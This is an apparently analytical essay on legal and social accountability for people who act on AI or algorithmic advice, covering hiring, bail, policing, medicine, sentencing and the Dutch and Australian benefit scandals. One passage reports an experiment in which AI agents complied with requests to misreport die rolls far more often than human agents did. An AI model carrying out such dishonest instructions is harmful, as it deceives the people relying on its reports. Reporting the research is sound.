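Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, participants were less likely to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the doctor's liability, so participants did not automatically penalize the doctor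 for following AI advice, even when it was unusual.

Doctors can also be blamed for ignoring an AI that was right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had spotted the problem than if it had missed it too. The doctor's mistake looks careless when the AI got it right, rather than understandable as it might if both had missed the problem.

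This could disadvantage patients whom a tool serves poorly, like the woman in Selbst's example of a missed diagnosis. Her lawyer would have to persuade jurors that the doctor should have caught what the software missed, and the doctor could cite the software as a second opinion. The jurors might not learn that the software was less reliable for women unless someone had tested it and produced the results. Neither of these experiments involved a biased tool, so they don't show how jurors would react to evidence of bias.

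Jurors might also blame the tool, although it can't pay damages to the patient. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people held medical AI partly responsible alongside the clinician who supervised it.

### What a vignette leaves out of a trial

Participants in these experiments were told in a few sentences what had gone wrong. The lending audit attributed the fault to the team, and the bail researchers suspected racial bias. In a real discrimination case, the parties can spend years arguing about whether the tool was biased, as Workday and the job applicants suing it are doing. A juror who hears weeks of statistics might lose track of who did what with the tool, or might find that the user's actions are the only part of the case they understand.

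Lawyers and judges also try to influence how jurors reason. Avery's passage about handovers moved the average by 11 points, and a defence lawyer could call an expert to make the same argument. But the other side could call its own expert, and a judge might not let either expert say flatly that no human would have caught the mistake. Jurors then discuss the case, which Avery did not test. Avery notes that discussion sometimes makes a group's views more extreme, which could increase the bias against the human.

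The law has often determined who can be held liable before a jury hears the case. A rejected applicant can generally sue the employer, and perhaps the AI's maker, but not the recruiter. Yet most of these experiments asked people to choose between blaming a human and blaming a machine. Under Title VII, a judge normally decides disparate-impact claims without a jury. Many cases settle before a judge or jury can decide them, although lawyers' guesses about how jurors would react can influence the amount.

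Avery's participants differed widely, so the average is also a poor guide to any one person's verdict. If one person were drawn at random from the group with the AI adviser and another from the group with the human adviser, the first would put more of the fault on the judge only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the adviser made no difference. People's opinions of judges would probably predict their verdicts better than the type of adviser does.

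Vignettes are a better guide to blame outside court, where colleagues and newspaper readers often form an opinion from a few facts, without instruction on the law. But the people whose opinion matters most to a recruiter are her managers, who may have chosen the tool and set her deadline. That would give them a reason to blame her that a stranger reading a vignette doesn't have.

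## Whether the threat of blame makes users more careful

A recruiter who expects her managers to blame her for mistakes may check an AI tool's advice more thoroughly, which is part of the case for holding users accountable. But she may also follow the advice more closely, because a decision the tool recommended is easier to defend than one it advised against.

### Why agreeing can be the safe choice

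A recruiter who fears blame protects herself best by agreeing with the hiring tool, even when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose the tool rejects an applicant who looks good to her. If she overrules it and he does badly in the job, the records will show that she ignored the software. If she lets the rejection stand, nobody will learn how well he would have done.

*Defensive reliance* means following advice because it will be easy to justify rather than because it seems right. In the employer's records it looks the same as automation bias, which is trusting the tool too much, but a defensive user may not trust the tool at all. Training defensive users to spot the tool's mistakes would do little good, because they have already spotted them.

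Some people may be more prone to rely on AI than others. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 participants tried to tell food facts from myths. Those who generally prefer to leave decisions to others were more likely to consult an AI and reported relying on it more. But they faced no blame for wrong answers, so the result reflects temperament rather than fear of blame.

### Experiments on accountability and automation

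*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, provides the best-known evidence that accountability makes people check automated advice. Participants worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Expecting to answer for something else, such as speed, did not reduce these errors.

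Accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks, according to a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock that Wilkins (2019) summarises in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*. People who do know can give the audience what it wants. A recruiter usually has a good idea of what her managers think of the tool, because they bought it. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, similarly suggests that anticipating the preferences of the person one answers to can make decisions worse.

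Professional pilots responded less to being told they would be accountable than Skitka's participants did. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated routes in which the automation sometimes went wrong. The accountability instructions had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, possibly because the pilots already felt highly accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

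Later evidence is limited. Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability when people work with automation, and ran another in which 40 participants played a computer simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest thought nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of 11 measures, but not on how prepared they felt to justify their actions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes only among students who were not held accountable. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) also reports that pressure to perform well improved people's decisions with AI advice.

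Each of these tasks had a right answer that the researchers knew, and participants could often find it by looking harder. Closer checking may help a recruiter catch individual mistakes, but not a pattern spread over 400 applications. A registered trial called *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is now directly varying people's accountability for an AI tool's errors, but it concerns product demand forecasts and runs until December 2027.

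### Bail decisions in Kentucky

The most substantial evidence from real decisions concerns bail. Within a day or so of an arrest, a Kentucky judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to get out of jail before trial. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In 2011 the score ran from 0 to 24 and was based mostly on criminal history. An official phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge then decided in a few minutes.

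In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk or moderate-risk defendants, who made up 90% of all defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the risk score was calculated. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. She analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013.

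She compared the change in decisions for defendants who got the recommendation with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not get it. She also looked at defendants near the cut-off, since someone with 13 points got the recommendation and someone with 14 did not, although they posed nearly the same risk. After the law took effect, decisions not to require money rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

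Some of that increase may have come from the score itself, because the new law also required judges to consider it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, she concluded that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges had previously let 20 of every 100 such defendants out without money bail, they would now let out 26 to 28. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without a score.

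Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a person kept in jail would have behaved. In her model, the judge weighs the expected harm of each choice to the judge's reputation. Suppose that requiring money for release has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would do 2 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1. Releasing him without it carries a 15% risk that he will commit another crime or miss his court date, which would do 10 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1.5. The judge therefore requires money. If the judge can blame a bad outcome partly on the legislature's recommendation, the harm might drop from 10 units to 6 and the expected harm to 0.9, so the judge would release the same defendant despite having learned nothing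 new about him.

This explanation fits the figures, but nobody observed the judges' motives. They may have followed the recommendation because it came from their legislature, or because it indicated what level of risk the state considered acceptable. Albright is more cautious in the abstract that the Minneapolis Fed published, saying only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". In the survey experiments about a judge and a drunk driver, following a program's advice did not reduce the blame. If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges either faced a more forgiving public or overestimated how much the recommendation would protect them. Their behaviour would depend more on the blame they expected than on what the public would really have thought.

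The same reasoning suggests that a harsh recommendation would make judges harsher, though this was not tested in the study of the Kentucky law. Albright offers anecdotes instead. After a defendant released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist described being reluctant to let a student go once an algorithm had rated the student high-risk. If a tool wrongly rates Black defendants as riskier, fear of blame would give a judge a reason to follow the wrong rating.

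In slides on an earlier version of the study, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. A judge could depart from a recommendation by giving an official a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

The law also changed less than its supporters had hoped. An American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia (2018) found that reforms built on risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This variation means that many judges felt free to disagree. The brief is compatible with Albright, who measured the conditions that judges set at the first decision rather than the number of people in jail. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who use the scores to manage their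 own legitimacy, which would give them reasons to cite a score in some cases and ignore it in others.

### Managers with a bad forecast

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested defensive reliance more directly, in an experiment with 143 German-speaking managers. They asked the managers to set next year's production of walking frames. Each manager received a deliberately poor sales forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. Managers earned more for accuracy, and anyone who missed by over 10% had to write a justification for the management board. But some managers were told that they wouldn't have to justify a miss if they left the forecast unchanged, however wrong it turned out to be.

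Managers relied more on a human expert's forecast when they could shift blame to the expert, as the theory of defensive reliance predicts. They changed the forecast by an average of 2.8% when they could shift blame and by 5.1% when they couldn't. With an AI adviser, the figures were 6.0% and 5.2%, so being able to shift blame did not make managers more willing to accept the AI's forecast. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that their bosses would let them blame a machine. Managers who felt more comfortable dealing with the AI adjusted its forecast less.

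The groups were small, one with only 23 managers, and the difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The stakes were also low, since a 200-character justification was enough. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that users will always blame the software. They may do so only when they expect their managers to accept the excuse.

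### Handing a moral decision to AI

People may also want to escape their own guilt, even if nobody else would blame them. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), 5,639 people faced a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group.

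In the first experiment, which involved 800 people, mostly students, 17% handed the decision to the AI and 7% to the other person. In a larger sample from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most people kept the decision, but more gave it to the AI than to the other person. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, more people delegated to the AI (30% compared with 26%) and fewer to a person (16% compared with 21%).

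Those who delegated felt less responsible, particularly if they delegated to the AI. People also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions slightly higher when the donation was real and they could delegate to it. Hüholt and Szech suspect they were talking themselves into trusting it. Yet when students explained why they had chosen the AI, 44% said it would decide better and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who chose a human delegate, 4% said the person would decide better and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Either the students sincerely thought the AI would decide better, or saying so was a more respectable excuse for delegating.

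None of the participants faced punishment or received biased advice. Those who delegated gave up the decision, so they were more like an employer that lets software send rejections than a recruiter who has to approve each one.

In a related experiment, *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let participants divide $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% had ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this took much longer, and they gave away significantly less than the others. People with more concern for others were more likely to use ChatGPT, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid, so the difference was not just due to selfish people choosing it. But *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people less selfish in a game about a danger facing the whole group.

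### Cheating without having to say so

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Other participants instructed a machine to report for them. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to specify which number to report for each roll, about half did when they chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 15% chose full accuracy when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

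More people asked for cheating when they could do so less explicitly. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, because someone who picks "profit" never has to tell the machine to lie. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they did not request significantly more cheating from a machine than from a human, but the machines were far more likely to comply. About half of the human agents refused to cheat completely, even though they would have earned more by complying.

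These experiments measured what people ask a machine to do, not whether they check its advice, so they bear mainly on managers and makers. A manager who would never write "reject women who might have children" could tell a tool to find people who will stay for ten years, without asking how it does so. A threat to punish explicit instructions to discriminate would not deter that manager, but a duty to examine how the tool's target affects different groups would be harder to evade.

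### Managers who felt more responsible

*Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three more experiments, in which more than 400 managers considered using candidates' sensitive personal information to recruit more effectively. Managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical breach when an algorithm recommended it than when the human resources department did. The source of the recommendation made no difference when the scenario involved no breach. The university's *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability* reports a similar result for questionable marketing decisions.

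The Poznań experiments measured how responsible managers felt, but managers who feel responsible may still not check the advice or reject it. The managers could also see the ethical problem in the recommendation, which was to use sensitive data. A recruiter who sees a biased score usually doesn't know what is wrong with it.

These results conflict with Hüholt and Szech's less than they first appear to, because the managers in the Poznań experiments still had to make the decision themselves. In the donation experiment, too, people who kept the decision felt slightly more responsible if they could have handed it to an AI rather than a person, and only those who handed it over felt much less responsible. A user may therefore feel fully responsible for a decision she knows is hers, but lose that feeling if her employer lets her treat the tool's output as the decision.

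### What users should have to answer for

Employers and lawmakers can threaten users with penalties for bad outcomes, make them give reasons for their decisions, or penalise them for departing from the tool's recommendations. The evidence is better for some of these measures than for others.

In Skitka's experiment, people who had to answer for accuracy made fewer errors, which gives some support to penalizing bad outcomes. But penalties work only if someone can identify the errors, and an employer rarely learns that it rejected a good applicant. An employer that punishes only the mistakes it can see encourages the recruiter to reject people whenever she can cite the tool to justify it. Kentucky's judges had much the same incentive to be strict before the recommendation made leniency safer for them.

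Penalties for departing from the tool increase agreement with it. Aschauer and colleagues cite 2007 research by Robert Fildes and Paul Goodwin, which found that forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments when they had to explain them in writing. Greater agreement may be useful if the tool is fairer than its users, as it might be where judges overrule lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. If the tool is biased, penalties discourage the corrections that human oversight is supposed to provide. An employer therefore needs good evidence about the tool before penalising overrides.

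A duty to give reasons has the most support, provided it applies equally to agreeing and disagreeing with the tool. Lerner and Tetlock also favoured audiences that care more about how people reach a decision than about its outcome. If the recruiter has to justify only her overrides, she can avoid the work by agreeing with the tool. Her employer could ask her to justify 18 decisions picked at random from the 400, so that agreeing would not save her time. If she followed the tool every time, about 14 of the 18 would be rejections, and she would have to explain what was wrong with each rejected applicant.

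Users who must explain their decisions about AI recommendations should know about this duty before they start, but not which decisions their employer will review. Preferably, someone other than the manager who chose the tool should read their reasons, since users could guess what that manager wants to hear. The reviewer also has to read the reasons properly, or users will soon learn that "not a good fit" is enough.

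The support for requiring recruiters to give reasons comes mostly from studies that did not involve biased advice, so an employer should test the requirement. It could give its recruiters a set of old applications in which it has deliberately marked down some good candidates, and require only half of the recruiters to give reasons. If that half selected no more of the marked-down candidates than the others, that would suggest the requirement was not making them more careful.

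## When individual police officers, doctors, judges and officials are held to account

The recruiter in the hiring example is unlikely to be held liable in court, because US discrimination law makes her employer liable instead. Some other users can be sued personally for acting on a tool's advice. A wrongly arrested man can sue the detective, and a patient can sue her doctor. But a defendant can't sue the judge who sentenced him, and government officials usually answer to a minister or an inquiry rather than to the people they harmed.

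### Police officers

In policing, a case against the individual is usually easier to prove than one against the employer, which is the reverse of hiring. Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, lets people sue an official personally for violating their constitutional rights. A city is not liable merely because it employs that official. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation.

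Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in January 2020 for a theft from a watch shop. A facial recognition program had matched his driving licence photo to a poor still from the shop's security video. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photos. Police held him for about 30 hours. According to Williams, one of the detectives who questioned him said the computer must have got it wrong. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) stresses that AI systems have no agency, and blaming the computer leaves open which person made the mistake.

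In April 2021 Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says the suit accused the detective of misleading a magistrate by omitting facts from his warrant request, and the city of having no policy on facial recognition. The city settled for $300,000 in 2024, according to White's (2024) *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that the city also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the detective had misled the magistrate. Detroit's police chief called the arrest "sloppy", and the only personal consequence he reported was discipline within the department.

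Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) ruled on the claims against the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, and describes the investigation. The victim told police that a man had taken his car at gunpoint and that a woman the victim had spent time with was involved. Oliver found a video of the woman at a petrol station and sent stills to the department's intelligence unit. A facial recognition search produced 73 candidates. An analyst narrowed them down to Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. Another detective put a photo of her from eight years earlier in a lineup, and the victim picked it. Oliver then wrote the warrant request, which a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved.

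When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that this was the wrong woman, because Woodruff was visibly pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Oliver testified that she told her superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and informed the magistrate, but could not cancel a valid warrant. Woodruff had contractions in her cell and went to hospital after her release that evening. The court dismissed the charges nearly three weeks later.

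Oliver no longer had the authority to stop the arrest when she learned that Woodruff was pregnant. Her later conduct is harder to defend, because two days after the arrest she requested a warrant for Woodruff's phone records without mentioning the pregnancy.

Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver in August 2025. The US Constitution lets police arrest people on *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to believe they committed a crime, so Woodruff's innocence did not decide the case. Probable cause requires more than a suspicion but much less than proof. Police often have to act before anyone knows who is guilty, so the test protects an officer who had good grounds but turned out to be wrong. A false match alone therefore doesn't make an arrest unlawful.

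An officer who obtained a warrant normally has a complete defence. To overcome it, the plaintiff must prove that the officer gave the magistrate false information or left something out, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then corrects the warrant request and decides whether it would still have justified an arrest.

Woodruff's lawyer pointed to three omissions: the age of the photo, the pregnancy, and a tattoo on Woodruff's arm. Levy saw no sign that Oliver had known about the first two. Oliver had reviewed a police record that mentioned the tattoo, and she had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Levy said that leaving out the tattoo may have been negligent, but negligence isn't enough, and the tattoo could have been small or hidden. The lawyer also argued that a 15-minute drive to Woodruff's house would have cleared her. Levy found that Oliver had no legal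 duty to make the drive when she knew of no evidence that Woodruff was innocent.

This test is much more lenient toward users than the ordinary idea of blame. When philosophers assess blame, they consider what a person could reasonably have found out, but Levy had to concentrate on what Oliver knew and what she told the magistrate.

The ruling left open the most important question about the software, which is whether a lineup can properly confirm a facial recognition match. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) argued that it can't, because the software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick the lookalike. If the real suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. The brief also cited studies showing more false matches for women, young people and people of colour. Levy took these points seriously but did not decide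 the question, because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt the argument.

Even if he had adopted it and won, Levy thought Oliver would probably have had *qualified immunity*. Officials with this protection do not have to pay damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. To show that, the plaintiff usually needs an earlier case with facts similar enough to have given the official fair warning. It seems harsh to make a detective pay for failing to guess how judges will apply an old rule to a new technology. But if judges keep dismissing cases because there is no earlier one, later plaintiffs won't have one to cite either.

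The city had left Woodruff's case by agreement in November 2024, so she had no one left to recover money from. Her lawyer said that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling and that he planned to appeal, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Oliver fared worse outside court. After Woodruff sued, police leaders defended the software and were harsh on a detective, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The department has since banned officers from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup.

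In November 2026, a federal judge allowed a wrongful-arrest suit to proceed against Ryan Kilmer, a Kentucky detective accused of relying solely on a facial recognition match. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He refused Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, and saw good reason to think that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

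Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio's claims have not gone to trial. If they are true, Kilmer is easier to blame than Oliver, because Oliver had a witness who said he had spent hours with the suspect, while Kilmer had only the match. According to the complaint, officers were also supposed to treat a match only as a lead under his department's policy. The ruling may matter to other officers too, because Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal circuit, and Levy noted that decisions by courts within the circuit can help to clearly establish a right.

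Robert Dillon was arrested after a facial recognition program wrongly flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Florida. His *First Amended Complaint* (2026) names two individuals, a city and a sheriff as defendants. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), his arrest is one of more than a dozen in recent years linked to facial recognition.

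Officers who lose such cases rarely pay the damages themselves. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that officers in 44 large US jurisdictions had paid 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases. At that rate, officers would pay $60 of a settlement the size of Williams's. An officer can still spend years as a defendant, as Oliver did for about two years in Woodruff's case.

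### Doctors

Doctors in private practice have no such immunity. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that her doctor fell below the *standard of care*, which is what a competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances, and that this injured her. The parties usually call other doctors as expert witnesses to testify about what the standard required.

Suppose doctors normally order a heart scan for certain symptoms, but a program trained mostly on men recommends sending a woman home. If her doctor follows the advice and she has a heart attack, he will probably be liable because he departed from the standard of care. If he overrules the program and orders the scan, he is safe from liability even if it finds nothing. If the program instead recommends a scan that doctors would not normally order, and he wrongly rejects the advice, he is probably still safe because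 he gave ordinary care. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analyzed such cases in 2019 and concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. Real juries may be less predictable, since mock jurors were harder on radiologists who had missed something the AI caught.

The standard of care can change as a tool becomes common. If most hospitals adopt a program and it performs well, a doctor who ignores it without a reason may one day fall below that standard.

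This test works well when only the tool is biased, but it protects the doctor when ordinary practice includes the same bias. For years, American laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that raised the result for Black patients, in one widely used version by about 16%. Patients not yet on dialysis could start building up waiting time for a transplant once their result fell to 20. So a white patient with a result of 18 qualified, while a Black patient of the same age and sex with an identical blood test got about 21 and did not qualify.

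A doctor who used that formula was doing what competent doctors did, so his patient would have had a very weak malpractice case. The remedy came from the national transplant network, which could act without deciding whether any doctor was to blame. In 2023 it began requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024 more than 14,000 people had been credited with an average of about two years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported.

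A 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", which include simple formulas and flowcharts as well as AI. The rule applies to the department's own health programmes, the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, and organisations and practices that receive the department's money, including nearly every hospital. A doctor who runs her own practice and takes Medicare patients can be bound by the rule, but if she works for a hospital, the duty generally falls on the hospital. The rule does not cover software companies that receive no money from the department.

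Since May 1, 2025, those bound by the rule have had to make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use a protected trait as an input and reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The department said that what is reasonable depends partly on an organisation's size and resources, so a large hospital must do more than a village clinic. It said it would also consider whether the organisation used the tool as the maker intended, what the maker had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating its tools.

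The duty to search has a large gap because it covers only inputs that measure a protected trait directly. It clearly covers the kidney formula, which used race as an input. A hospital need not look for a model that ranks patients by past spending, because the model uses no such input, but the general ban still applies if the model discriminates.

The rule was still in force at the end of 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's gender identity provisions but left the duties on race, age and disability in place. Vigorous enforcement is unlikely while the federal government is abandoning disparate impact. Patients can sue under the Affordable Care Act themselves, but some courts don't let them base a claim on disparate impact, and the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress in 2022.

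Malpractice therefore remains the greater risk for the individual doctor. Insurance usually covers the payment, but the insurer must report it to a national data bank that hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there. A settlement can stay on a doctor's record for years, unlike one that a city reaches on a detective's behalf.

### Judges

Judges have more freedom to reject a recommendation than almost any other user, and they face the least personal liability for following one. A defendant can instead challenge the sentence, as happened in *State v. Loomis*, a ruling Green criticised for trusting judges to correct a flawed tool.

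In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned this when he refused probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check a secret formula for errors, that the score described groups rather than him, and that the program wrongly took his sex into account.

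Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 2016 but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score can help a judge decide whether an offender could safely stay in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. The court allowed the scores to take sex into account because doing so made the predictions more accurate. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

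The court also required each score to come with a written warning that, among other things, the formula is secret, nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders too highly. A judge who has read this can't claim to be unaware of the risk. But the warning doesn't indicate whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much, so it is little help to a conscientious judge.

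The rule about the deciding factor is also hard to enforce. Suppose a judge is undecided between probation and prison, and a high score tips him towards prison. He can truthfully list the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record as reasons, since both were in the file. An appeal court can read those reasons but cannot tell what he would have decided without the score.

A defendant who thinks the judge was careless can't sue for damages, because judges have *judicial immunity* for judicial acts. This is much stronger than a police officer's qualified immunity and covers even malicious decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied it to an Indiana judge who had let a mother have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised without a hearing and without the girl's knowledge. The main exceptions are acts outside the judicial role and cases over which the judge had no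 jurisdiction at all.

Judges are protected from lawsuits over their decisions because nearly every case has a loser, and a judge who feared being sued might favour whichever side was more likely to sue. This reasoning applies whether or not the judge deserves blame. The loser can instead appeal to a higher court, which can change a wrong decision but won't make the judge pay damages. An appeal can shorten a sentence, but it does not compensate anyone for the months already spent in prison.

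Judges can still lose their jobs, though usually for leniency. In 2018 Californian voters removed Aaron Persky, who had sentenced a student to six months in jail for sexual assault. They removed him even though a probation report had recommended a short jail term and the state's judicial conduct commission had cleared him of misconduct. No software was involved. The case supports Albright's view that leniency is risky for judges, but not her view that a recommendation makes it safer.

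### Dutch officials and the childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents, many with a migrant background, as fraudsters over their childcare benefits. It could demand repayment of a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the authority used a learning model to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had factored in whether applicants were Dutch citizens, and called this discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the civil servants who reviewed the flagged applications received no information about why the model had picked each one, which put them in much the same position as the recruiter.

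The model selected whom to check, but officials at the authority decided to demand all the money back. They relied on a harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted unlawfully in a group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice.

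The consequences fell mainly on politicians. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of benefits, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published the report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and in January 2021 the whole government resigned. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won an election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. His resignation was a form of accountability that did not depend on proof of what he personally knew.

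No official went to prison. The finance ministry had reported the tax authority to prosecutors, but in January 2021 they decided not to open a criminal investigation. They said the authority shared the state's immunity from prosecution and that they had found no grounds to suspect individual employees of the alleged crimes. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, so in effect one part of the state paid another. The government offered each wronged parent at least €30,000.

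### Australian officials and Robodebt

Australia went further in identifying who had done what in the Robodebt scheme. The scheme relied on a simple calculation that had no basis in law. It did not use a biased model, and it raised no claim of discrimination of this kind. From 2015 to 2019 the welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

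Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income averaged A$500 a fortnight over the year. The system could treat her as having earned A$500 in each fortnight for which she had correctly reported no income, and calculate that she owed money. She then had to prove that she didn't, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way.

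Front-line staff could see some of these errors but had very little control over them. Colleen Taylor, one of these staff, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to warn that the agency was in effect stealing from the people it served. But managers had set targets that rewarded sending more notices, as the European Data Protection Supervisor noted.

A Royal Commission, an inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging income in this way was unlawful. It also criticised several former ministers, including Scott Morrison, who rejected its findings about him.

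The Australian Public Service Commission then examined individual officials, and in September 2024 it announced that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each headed the department that ran the scheme. Both disputed the findings. The commission criticised Campbell for, among other things, failing to seek legal advice or respond properly to complaints from staff.

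The penalties were mild compared with the harm. Some of the officials still in government service were demoted, fined or reprimanded, but the commission could not discipline those who had left. Campbell resigned from a highly paid defence post soon after the Royal Commission reported. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed this decision in February 2025 after a watchdog criticised its handling of the matter. The public paid most of the cost, including a further A$475 million in compensation the government agreed to in 2025.

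### Did the consequences match control and knowledge?

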